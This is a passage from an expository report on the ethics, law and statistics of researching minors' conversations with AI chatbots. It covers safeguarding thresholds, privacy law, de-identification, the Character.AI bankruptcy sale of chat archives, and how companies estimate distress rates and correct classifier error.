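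For donated logs, it may be enough to have a clinician on call while participants upload their logs and while researchers read them. Each participant should also answer a few questions about their safety on the day they donate, so that the team doesn't have to guess from old messages how they are now. Funders have begun to ask about such plans. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), a $5 million programme, requires applicants who want to study minors to explain how they will respond to disclosures of harm and what clinical or safeguarding expertise they have.

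The thresholds for contact might look like this, although the time limits are matters of judgement:

| What the reader finds | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Suicidal intent from the past few days | The clinician rings the participant at once, then a parent, then emergency services if the danger is immediate |
| Older suicidal intent | The clinician reads the later messages that day and rings the participant within a few days |
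| A joke or song lyric about suicide | The reader makes a note, and asks the clinician if in doubt |
| Suspected abuse, however old | The clinician reports it to the state agency or police without first ringing the home |
| A possible sexual image of a minor | The reader closes the file, copies nothing and calls the university's lawyer, who contacts law enforcement |

It is harder to decide how to respond to self-injury without suicidal intent. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting participants after every report of it could discourage them from reporting and defeat the purpose of the study. A clinician should decide case by case whether to contact them. For the hardest cases, *Ethical Issues in Measuring Biomarkers in Children's Environmental Health* suggests asking an outside group for advice. Researchers with a study to protect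 would then not be deciding alone.

Participants need to know all this before they agree. Every expert who answered Nock and colleagues' question on consent wanted participants to know that the team might break confidentiality because of their answers, and that they must not rely on the study to keep them safe. For a teenager, the form could be blunt: "We will read your messages in about three weeks. Nobody is checking them tonight." It should also give a crisis line number and explain that a call from the team doesn't mean automatic admission to hospital.

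### Does a promise to report drive honest teenagers away?

A teenager who learns that researchers report abuse may leave out conversations about home or refuse to take part. In an interview for *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a practitioner discussing chatbots warned that telling a child that school staff must report abuse would probably scare the child out of seeking help. Cha and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that children may withhold sensitive information when adults can't promise confidentiality. Researchers with a strict reporting rule could therefore miss the children in most danger and conclude that few exist.

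The objection is sound, but weaker for old logs than for interviews. The girl wrote her messages before she had heard of the study, so a warning can change only what she shares. Researchers can roughly estimate how much is missing by asking participants to record how many conversations they left out, without saying what was in them. They could also run a separate anonymous study and compare the results. *Study Protocol for an Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* describes a German project on suicidal thoughts that never asks for names. Nock and colleagues' panel considered automated messages about where to find help sufficient for anonymous participants.

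Tanni and colleagues disclosed their duty to report and still recruited 173 young people, each of whom was required to have had at least two conversations that felt unsafe or uncomfortable. Nobody knows how many others the warning put off. Keeping quiet about the duty might bring in more participants, but a girl who confided in a study and then had an unexpected visit from a social worker would have good reason never to confide in anyone again.

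### Looking after the readers

Someone who labels conversations for a study may spend weeks reading about abuse and self-harm. Tanni and colleagues gave their research assistants mental health support and breaks. Yu and colleagues used adult volunteers, warned them what they might read, let them pause or withdraw at any time, and gave them counselling contacts. Their three labellers read 3,999 short exchanges between young people and chatbots and marked 918 as unsafe.

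One of the three labellers was an undergraduate. A student who depends on a supervisor for a reference may not feel free to stop, even if the consent form allows it, so someone other than the supervisor should check on labellers and have the power to move them to other work. Software can also reduce the amount of reading by filtering out homework conversations and passing on only those that need human judgement. Labellers will then see a higher proportion of upsetting material, so their shifts should be shorter.

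Labellers also need to know what happens after they raise an alarm. A labeller who finds a boy's eight-month-old message and hears nothing more may worry about him for weeks. The clinician can tell her that someone has spoken to him, without revealing his name or what he said. If the team has destroyed the link between conversations and identities, she won't get this news, and she should know that before she starts reading.

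## What does privacy law allow?

Even if an ethics board approves a study of minors' chats, the company that holds the chats must obey privacy law. That law mostly determines what the company may do with the chats, depending on the child's age and where the child lives. It seldom requires the company to share data with researchers, though the EU's Digital Services Act lets some researchers request data from very large platforms.

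### American children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, protects children under 13. It applies to online services aimed at children, and to any other service whose operator actually knows a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the law through a rule it amended in 2025. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

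Before a service collects personal information from a child, it must tell a parent what it will collect and why, and get verifiable parental consent. "Verifiable" means that the service takes reasonable steps to check that the person consenting is the parent, for instance by charging a credit card or checking an identity document. Chat messages count as personal information if the service stores them with an identifier such as the child's email address.

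Under the amended rule, a parent can agree to the service and still refuse to let the company share the child's data with third parties, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The FTC has said that training AI doesn't qualify for that exception. A company also can't keep children's data indefinitely, and it must publish a policy explaining why it keeps the data and when it will delete it.

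Once a parent has agreed, the company can analyse a child's conversations for the purposes it described, which could include checking for harm. Sharing them with a university is harder because COPPA has no research exemption. The company would need the parent's separate consent to share identifiable conversations, and a written assurance that the university would keep them secure. COPPA restricts the disclosure only of identifiable data, so the company could share properly de-identified text without the parent's consent.

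COPPA also gives parents the right to see what a service has collected from their child and to have it deleted. A 12-year-old who tells a chatbot about trouble at home therefore has little legal protection against her parents reading the conversation, even if a researcher has promised her confidentiality.

COPPA doesn't protect many of the children it is meant for. If an 11-year-old enters a false birth year, a general-purpose service that doesn't know her real age has no duties to her under the law. This gives companies a reason not to check users' ages closely, since a company that learns a user is under 13 must get a parent's consent or delete the child's data.

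### American teenagers aged 13 to 17

No general federal privacy law covers minors once they turn 13. The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking a promise in a privacy policy. Federal law therefore lets a company do much of what its own policy permits with a 15-year-old's conversations, including studying them.

A 1986 federal law, the Stored Communications Act, may restrict what a chatbot company can share. It stops some providers from disclosing the contents of messages without the consent of the sender or the recipient. Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind, in which the provider carries messages between other people. It is unclear whether the law covers chatbots, because a chatbot's provider is arguably the recipient of the user's messages.

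Some states go further. California requires businesses to get permission before selling the data of anyone they know to be under 16. Those aged 13 to 15 can give permission themselves, but a parent must give it for younger children. Maryland bans the sale of a minor's data if the company knew or should have known the person's age.

New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, matters more to research because it limits how a company can use the data internally. If a company knows that a user is aged 13 to 17, it may process her data only with her informed consent or where strictly necessary for a listed purpose. Those purposes include fixing technical errors and protecting someone's life, but the Act expressly excludes research and development from the "internal business operations" it allows. A company could probably scan a New York teenager's messages for an immediate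 threat to her life without her consent, but it would need her consent to study whether a new chatbot personality made her lonelier.

Most general state privacy laws restrict university research less. Virginia's law, which many other states copied, does not restrict scientific research in the public interest if an ethics board or similar body oversees it and finds that the expected benefits outweigh the privacy risks. In such a state, a company could lawfully give a university a 16-year-old's identifiable conversations for such research, unless the company's privacy policy or another law forbade it.

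### Europe and Britain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people of every age. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the person concerned. Children's interests carry particular weight. A company would have a strong legitimate interest in preventing a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, but a weak one in finding out how to keep a 14-year-old talking.

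Where an online service relies on consent, a child can give it alone from age 16, although countries may lower this to as low as 13. Germany has kept 16, France chose 15 and Britain 13. These ages apply to using online services, so they don't determine who can agree to take part in a study.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for information about health, sex life and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly. A boy who asks a chatbot how to introduce his boyfriend to his grandmother has disclosed his orientation without naming it. A company can't know in advance which of a million conversations contain such disclosures, so it would be wise to treat the whole archive as sensitive.

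To use sensitive data, a company or university needs a further legal ground, such as explicit consent or a law that permits research. Those laws vary by country, so a study in several countries may have to meet several tests. Germany's law allows research without consent when the interest in the research considerably outweighs the person's interest in preventing it.

The GDPR relaxes several of its rules for scientific research. Companies may normally use data only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for, but scientific research counts as compatible. Researchers may keep data longer than the law normally allows, and may refuse a request to erase it if erasure would seriously impair the study. In return, they must use no more data than they need and replace names with codes where they can.

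A company may therefore analyse European teenagers' conversations to find harm, if it has a legal basis and a further ground for analysing sensitive ones. It may also share them with a university under similar conditions. But the GDPR doesn't require it to share, and fines for serious breaches can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, so a cautious company lawyer would find it safer to refuse.

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that commercial research can count as scientific, and lets people consent to an area of research rather than a single study. It also makes protecting a child from harm a recognised legitimate interest, so an organisation doesn't have to weigh it against the child's other interests each time. Researchers who rely on the law's research provisions generally can't use the data to make decisions about a particular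 person, so a team that finds a suicidal boy's message would have to rely on the safeguarding provisions to call him.

### Why deleting names does not de-identify a chat

Much of this law stops applying once a conversation no longer identifies anyone, but free text is difficult to anonymize. In an invented chat, a boy tells a chatbot that he missed water polo again because of his Crohn's disease and that everyone at Hillcrest School thinks he is faking. Two weeks earlier, he had asked for bus times from Port Ellery to the hospital.

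Suppose a boy tells a chatbot his name, town, school, sport and illness, and software deletes only the name. His town, Port Ellery, has 1,500 teenagers, 500 of whom go to his school, Hillcrest. Twelve of those play water polo, and only one has Crohn's disease. No single fact would identify him, but together they leave one boy, and the team photograph on the school's website gives his name. Anyone who makes the connection can then read everything else he told the chatbot.

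Deleting the school and the town as well would help, but he may also have mentioned the ferry, the new pool or Saturday's score against a rival team. Each detail can look harmless to someone checking a single conversation. A researcher could replace "water polo" with "a sport" and "Crohn's disease" with "an illness", but a study of how chatbots advise chronically ill teenagers would then lose details it needs.

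In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches for local services and for people who shared her surname. A chatbot log usually contains fuller sentences than a search log and more about the writer's feelings. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) that many people don't realise how easily months of detailed chats can identify them.

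The legal tests for identifiability differ. Under American ethics rules, data is identifiable if the researcher can readily identify the boy. Under the GDPR, it is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify him by means they are reasonably likely to use. State laws such as Virginia's and California's typically use the test of whether someone could reasonably link the data to him. They also require the company to commit publicly to leaving the data de-identified and to bind recipients by contract. The water polo chat might not be identifiable under the American ethics rules if the researcher lives in another country and has never heard of Port Ellery, but it might still be identifiable under the GDPR because his classmates know the place and could recognize him.

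In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that coded data may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. This could help a university that receives questionnaire scores, but it helps much less with conversations, because a child's own words can identify them without the key.

### Short retention and lost evidence

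Once a company deletes a conversation, it can't be stolen from the company or sold by its creditors. Short retention also protects a child from having something she wrote at 13 resurface at 23. The GDPR and COPPA both reflect these concerns by requiring companies to delete personal data they no longer need, although neither sets a fixed time limit.

Deletion also removes the evidence of harm. Suppose a girl starts asking a chatbot about diets in January and goes into hospital with an eating disorder in July. If the company keeps conversations for 30 days, investigators will find June's messages but not the ones that show how the disorder began. By deleting conversations to protect privacy, the company might also be deleting evidence of its own mistakes.

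When users choose what to delete, the remaining records are also biased. A teenager is more likely to delete a conversation about sex or self-harm than one about photosynthesis, so researchers who study the remaining records will tend to overestimate how often teenagers use chatbots for homework and underestimate how often they talk about distress.

Courts can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. OpenAI, which normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, objected that this broke its privacy commitments. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered it to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million de-identified conversations, far more than most academics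 could expect to obtain.

It would be better for a company to delete most conversations quickly, keep counts of the problems it found, and hold a small random sample for longer under tight security. If a child died or a family complained, the company could keep that account's records past their deletion date. California already allows a business to refuse a deletion request when erasing the data would seriously impair public-interest research, but only if the person gave informed consent to that research. A company can't keep everyone's chats just because a researcher might want them later.

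### The Character.AI bankruptcy

The companion app Character.AI shows what can happen to an archive when a company runs out of money. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its debts and the sale of its assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

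Its archive covered more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million, roughly one in ten, were registered to minors. These figures count accounts created up to March 2025 and use the ages people declared, according to 凤凰网's *一度与GPT齐名的公司，差点把2100万个账户的隐私偷偷卖了* (2026), a Chinese news portal article that draws on the states' court filings. The true share of minors may well be higher, since children have more reason than adults to lie about their age.

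*Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) describes chats in the archive in which users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and doctors, and chats in which some characters drew children into explicit sexual conversations. The company had linked each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and given risk scores to users it flagged.

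Users had received conflicting assurances about their personal information. The states quoted the privacy policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," but the policy also permitted a transfer of personal information if the company itself was sold. Smalley reports that the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them it would share nothing without their explicit permission.

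The date of the update could matter because American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information only if the company's policy on the day it files forbids passing that information to outsiders. The sale must then either be consistent with the policy or win the court's approval after a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser, has examined it. To approve the sale, the court must find that no one has shown it would break other laws. A company that rewrites its policy a few months before filing may escape the restriction, though Calli Schroeder, a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, overstated this when she described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge".

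Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Trustee and a coalition of states still asked for an ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not insist. The draft contract for bidders then omitted all nine of the states' conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). On 18 November the Oregon Department of Justice announced that the court had ordered the ombudsman's appointment (*Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). The Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist, to advise the court on any sale of accounts, chats or AI models.

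Meanwhile, Character.AI had found an opening bidder for the app and its data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. It selected the firm on 14 November, a day after the firm was registered in Delaware. The firm offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. That is less than 50 cents for each American account, although the price also included the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney had separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, but not to users' chats.

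In late November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the Smirks and Pangs terms. They objected that the contract did not require the buyer to keep the company's existing privacy promises or honor users' deletion requests, and that the buyer could resell the chats without telling anyone. They also objected that the contract named no parent company or investors, and that bidders had received information about safety failures that the court had not seen. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

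Their objection to the missing limits on the buyer seems stronger than an objection to any transfer would be. Existing users can keep their accounts only if someone holds the records, and California's privacy law doesn't count a transfer in bankruptcy as a sale if the new owner uses the data consistently with that law. But California also requires the new owner to respect choices that users made under the previous owner, such as opting out of having their data sold. A contract without such terms makes it easier for the buyer to treat the conversations as ordinary property.

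Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on 24 November, on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that chat histories would move with the platform so that people could keep using it, but that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them.

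That is a large concession to the states, but it leaves gaps. A 14-year-old who registered as a 22-year-old will probably count as an adult. A girl who confided in a character at 16 in 2024 is now 18, and the announcement doesn't explain whether the buyer will receive what she wrote as a child. It also doesn't explain what will happen to the records the buyer doesn't receive. Destroying them would protect the children but also eliminate what may be the largest collection of minors' conversations with companion chatbots. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025, so it can't collect such conversations again.

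The AI models may also retain some information from the excluded chats. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company has disclosed training its models on users' interactions, and that people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. Kentucky has alleged that Character.AI used minors' emotional disclosures for training and failed to obtain verifiable parental consent for children under 13. The states cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models as well as data. In one 2022 case, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built with information from children under 13 who used its Kurbo app.

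Neither sale was final in the first week of December 2026. The ombudsman had to report before any assets changed hands, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Judge Brendan Shannon was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them by the end of the month.

### What chatbots already share

Chatbot companies send smaller amounts of data to other companies every day. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots by opening an account on each, typing "pregnancy test near me", and recording where the browser sent data. Seventeen shared some information with at least one third party, most often an analytics or advertising company.

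Most of them did not share the conversation itself. Fifteen shared the chat's web address or a code identifying it, which could let an advertising company recognise when the same person returned to the same conversation. Some also shared names or email addresses. Three services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable pieces of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what appears on a user's screen to show a website's owner how people use the site.

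Character.AI, one of the 17, shared the addresses of chats with third parties, but Jazlan and colleagues did not find that it sent them what users wrote. The bankruptcy sale, by contrast, would give one buyer years of full conversations from millions of adults. The tracking discloses much less, but it happens while the company is financially healthy, and no judge or ombudsman reviews it.

Jazlan and colleagues found substantially less tracking in private chats than in ordinary ones, but they tested only websites, asked one question on each, and did not compare minors' accounts with adults'. Their findings can't establish whether any company broke the law on children's data. If a service knew that a user was 12, COPPA would require a parent's separate consent before the service passed identifiable data to an advertiser. For a 16-year-old in many American states, a sentence in the privacy policy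 might be enough.

A company that cites privacy when refusing to share teenagers' chats with a university may already be sending details of those chats to advertisers. But the university's request is usually more sensitive, because its researchers need to read what the teenagers wrote.

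## What can companies learn from their own logs?

A chatbot company can analyse more conversations in a day than outside researchers could collect in years. Within the legal limits on using children's data, it can study both sides of every exchange, including what its newest chatbot told teenagers last week, without recruiting anyone. Even the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the industry, considers company data the least biased kind, because it comes from enormous numbers of real users of the latest models.

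Suppose a company wants to know what share of its teenage users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week. It estimates which accounts belong to teenagers and draws a sample of their conversations. It runs a classifier over the sample, has people check some of the classifier's decisions, counts users or messages, and publishes a rate if it chooses to.

### Estimating who is a teenager

Many minors give a false date of birth, so a company that relies on stated ages will miss them. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would estimate ages automatically. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published that October, OpenAI's model bases its estimates on the account's age, when and how the person uses it, the topics of conversation and the stated age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that people automatically get a more restricted version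 of the chatbot if they give an age of 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18.

The best age cut-off for protecting children is different from the best one for counting them. OpenAI's policy is to treat users as minors when its system is unsure of their age. A 25-year-old who gets the restricted version by mistake is only slightly inconvenienced, but if the company uses the same classifications for its statistics, it will count that user's conversations as a teenager's.

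The company also learns more about its mistakes with adults than with teenagers. An adult wrongly placed on the restricted version can prove his age with a selfie or an identity document, but a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to complain. To estimate how many teenagers it misses, the company needs a group of users whose real ages it knows, such as families who agree to an age check.

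The Institute, which is partly funded by companies whose products it evaluates, tested accounts registered to adults. Over many days, none switched to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts lack the months of ordinary use that a real teenager's account would have, so this result doesn't show what share of real teenagers the system misses. But it suggests that plainly stating an age may not be enough to trigger the switch.

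### Sampling, labelling and counting

A random sample of conversations would contain too many from heavy users. To describe users, the company should pick accounts first and then examine all their conversations from a single week. The choice of week matters because teenagers may have different worries during exams than in the summer holidays.

The classifier is often a language model with written instructions about what to look for, and their wording can greatly change the result. A classifier told to look only for explicit signs of suicidal intent will probably miss a boy who writes that everyone would be happier without him. If the instructions include implicit signs, it will probably flag him, along with some teenagers who are only being dramatic.

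Clinicians then label some of the same conversations, ideally without knowing what the classifier decided. Their labels are treated as correct, although clinicians also disagree with one another. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), mental health experts judged whether the chatbot's replies were desirable and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random between two equally likely labels would agree half the time. Judging whether a user is in danger is a different task, but it is hardly easier when the only evidence is a few typed lines.

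If a classifier judges each message separately, counting the users it flags can also make heavy users appear more distressed than light users, even when there is no difference between them. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. A teenager who sends ten harmless messages in a week has a 1% chance of a false alarm, while one who sends 100 has a chance of nearly 10%.

### Summaries that spare staff from reading chats

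Companies have good reason to stop employees from browsing teenagers' private conversations. In 2024, Anthropic, which requires users of its chatbot Claude to be adults, described an alternative called Clio. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary that leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title, such as "help with exam stress". The system drops groups with too few users, so employees see only titles, descriptions and counts for the larger groups.

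OpenAI Signals, a public series of statistics on ChatGPT use, has similar protections. According to OpenAI (2026), software removes identifying details and classifies the messages, and the company publishes figures only for large groups. It also adds a controlled amount of random error to the statistics, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out much about any one person from them.

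These methods suit common topics better than rare ones. If the system drops topics that fewer than 1,000 users raise, a new self-harm challenge with 400 participants will not appear. Random error of 50 barely changes a count of 100,000 conversations about algebra, but it could double a count of 50 disclosures of abuse or reduce it to zero.

A summary can also leave out the one sentence that matters. In Egal and Taskin's example, a girl mentions abuse while asking about volcanoes, and an accurate summary would be "help with volcano homework". Software that summarises each conversation separately will miss a boy's shift from homework to loneliness to suicidal thoughts over six months, because no single conversation contains the change. And if the summarising model is closely related to the chatbot, it may miss the same hints the chatbot missed.

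People still have to check the software's output. In a large study of ChatGPT use that OpenAI published in 2025, researchers compared their classifiers with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, so that nobody had to read private messages. This protects users, but success on WildChat is weak evidence that a classifier labels 14-year-olds' messages correctly. A company could instead ask a few hundred families to let clinicians read the teenagers' conversations in full, then count the serious disclosures missing from the software's summaries.

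### The rates that companies have published

The best-known company figures on distress come from OpenAI's 2025 post, which covers ChatGPT users in general:

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

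ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% meant roughly 1.2 million people a week. The categories overlap, so their rates can't be added. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI also estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% across these areas. The company defined a satisfactory reply itself, with advice from clinicians. In a separate test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model met the standard 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate doesn't measure how often suicidal users received bad replies.

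None of these rates is for minors. OpenAI has published other figures about teenagers, but they are hard to interpret. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) states that in a given week, nearly nine in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users use it to learn, look something up, build a skill or get work done. That share would include a girl who asks one question about photosynthesis and then spends ten hours discussing her loneliness, because it counts users rather than how they divide their time.

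OpenAI gave more figures on 7 October 2026. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that under 2% of teenagers used it for more than three hours straight. Two per cent of 10 million teenage users would be 200,000 people. The reported figures cover time and habits and include no rate of distress or self-harm. They also depend on OpenAI's ability to recognise teenagers, and teenagers it mistakes for adults may use ChatGPT differently.

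OpenAI found that when a reminder to take a break appeared in a teenager's conversation, the teenager paused or left within five minutes nearly half the time. Many conversations end within five minutes anyway, so this doesn't show that the reminders work. The company could find out by withholding the reminder from a random group of conversations and comparing how soon they ended.

OpenAI's more general studies leave minors out. The 2025 usage study excluded users under 18, as Gizmodo noted, and people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages. Signals excludes anyone with a declared age under 18, as well as people who have refused to let OpenAI train its models on their conversations. OpenAI presents both exclusions as protections for users. But teenagers who lie about their age can remain in the data, where a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 is counted as an adult.

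### Why an accurate classifier can be mostly wrong

If 1,500 of 1,000,000 accounts (0.15%) involve true suicidal intent, a classifier that detects 90% of these cases flags 1,350 and misses 150. If it also correctly clears 99.9% of the other 998,500 accounts, it wrongly flags about 999. About 57% of the 2,349 flagged accounts would then be true cases.

If the classifier clears only 99% of the other accounts, it wrongly flags 9,985. The total number of flags rises to 11,335, of which 12% are correct. A company that published the raw count would report a rate of 1.13%, more than seven times the true rate. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 666 accounts without a case for every account with one, so even a small error rate among the healthy majority produces more false flags than there are real cases.

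A classifier's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases it flags. Its specificity is the share of other accounts it leaves unflagged, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Requiring stronger evidence for a flag usually improves precision but lowers sensitivity. A company can tolerate many false alarms if it responds to flags by sending a helpline number, because an unnecessary number does little harm, but false alarms are a greater concern if it alerts parents.

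OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares its task to screening for a rare disease. It doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the 0.15% for classifier errors. Suppose it didn't, and the classifier found 90% of real cases. If the classifier correctly cleared 99.9% of other users, the true rate would be about 0.06%, or 450,000 people a week. If it cleared 99.99%, the true rate would be about 0.16%, or more than 1.2 million. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer without knowing the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

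### Correcting the count

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical tests in 1978, and it works equally well for classifiers:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line of the formula removes the false alarms, and dividing by the bottom line corrects for the missed cases. In the first example, the flagged rate is 0.002349, the specificity is 0.999 and the sensitivity is 0.9. The formula gives 0.001349 ÷ 0.899, or 0.0015, which is the true rate of 0.15%. It also gives 0.15% for the far worse classifier that flagged 11,335 accounts.

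When cases are rare, however, the formula needs a very precise value for specificity. If the company believes that its classifier clears 99.9% of healthy accounts but it really clears 99.8%, the corrected rate would be 0.26% instead of the true 0.15%. Suppose clinicians read 10,000 healthy accounts and find ten false alarms. The best estimate of the specificity is 99.9%, but by chance alone the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 99.8% to 99.95%. The formula can even give an impossible result. If the classifier flagged only 800 of the million accounts, the corrected number of cases would be about minus 222.

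Companies can avoid part of this problem by labelling a random sample of the flagged accounts, which gives the precision directly. If 57% of 2,349 flags are correct, the classifier has found about 1,350 cases. To estimate how many it missed, clinicians would also need to read some unflagged accounts. This would be slow, because only 150 of the 997,651 unflagged accounts contain a case, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain one or two. Reading many accounts that the classifier nearly flagged and fewer of the others, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, would be more efficient.

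A correction that works for adults can also fail for teenagers, who may use different slang. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) invited research on expressions that classifiers may miss. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of suicidal adults but only 60% of suicidal teenagers, and the company applies the adult correction to both. If 0.15% of teenagers were suicidal, the company would estimate 0.10%. The company should measure its classifier's errors separately for teenagers, and probably again whenever their slang changes.

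Even a perfect correction applies only to the total, so the company can learn that about 999 of its flags are false but can't identify which ones.

### When the ages are wrong too

Suppose 100,000 of the million accounts belong to teenagers, and that 0.4% of teenagers and 0.1% of adults show suicidal intent. The age model correctly flags 80% of the teenagers but also wrongly flags 5% of adults, so its list contains 80,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults. Even with a distress classifier that makes no mistakes, the company would find 320 teenagers and 45 adults with suicidal intent on that list, a rate of 0.29%. This understates the teenage rate by more than a quarter because the list includes so many adults.

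If the company knows how often its age model errs, it can calculate the true rates for teenagers and adults. Teenagers make up 64% of the list and adults 36%, so the list's overall rate of 0.29% must equal 64% of the teenage rate plus 36% of the adult rate. The accounts that the model classifies as adult supply a second equation. Solving the two together gives 0.4% for teenagers and 0.1% for adults.

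This works only if the age model is as accurate for distressed users as for others of the same age. It may not be, because it guesses ages from conversation topics and activity times. It might, for example, mistake a girl who writes about despair at two in the morning for an adult. If the model recognised only half of the 400 suicidal teenagers, the rate on its list would fall to 0.20%, half the true figure.

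The model could also inflate the teenage rate if it treated emotional messages as a sign of youth, because it would then count distressed adults as teenagers. A company should therefore test its age model on distressed users whose ages it has verified, and recalculate the teenage rate using only accounts with verified ages. Families who agree to verification may differ from other families, but a large gap between the two rates would be a reason to doubt the first.

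### Who decides what the public learns

A company that measures its own product chooses the definitions and decides whether and when to publish the results. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its methods will change. It is reasonable to replace a poor classifier, but a narrower definition of suicidal intent would lower the measured rate even if users were no better off. Running the old and new classifiers on the same sample would show how much of any fall in the rate came from the change in method.

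OpenAI published its October 2026 figures on teenagers in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, which also announced a tool for planning college applications. On the same day, Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls became active, which can take hours. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. OpenAI could largely settle the argument by publishing how long real alerts take to reach parents.

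Companies also have a financial reason to be careful about what they write down, because internal research can become evidence in court. Geo News reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Several disputes about Meta's earlier research show how these conflicts of interest can arise and why leaked findings also need careful reading.

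In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published findings from internal research by Facebook (now Meta). According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, that some of the research involved just 40 teenagers, and that it couldn't establish cause. It added that for 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Facebook was right about the denominator, since a third of girls with body image issues is fewer than a third of all girls. But outsiders could examine that objection only because someone had leaked the slides.

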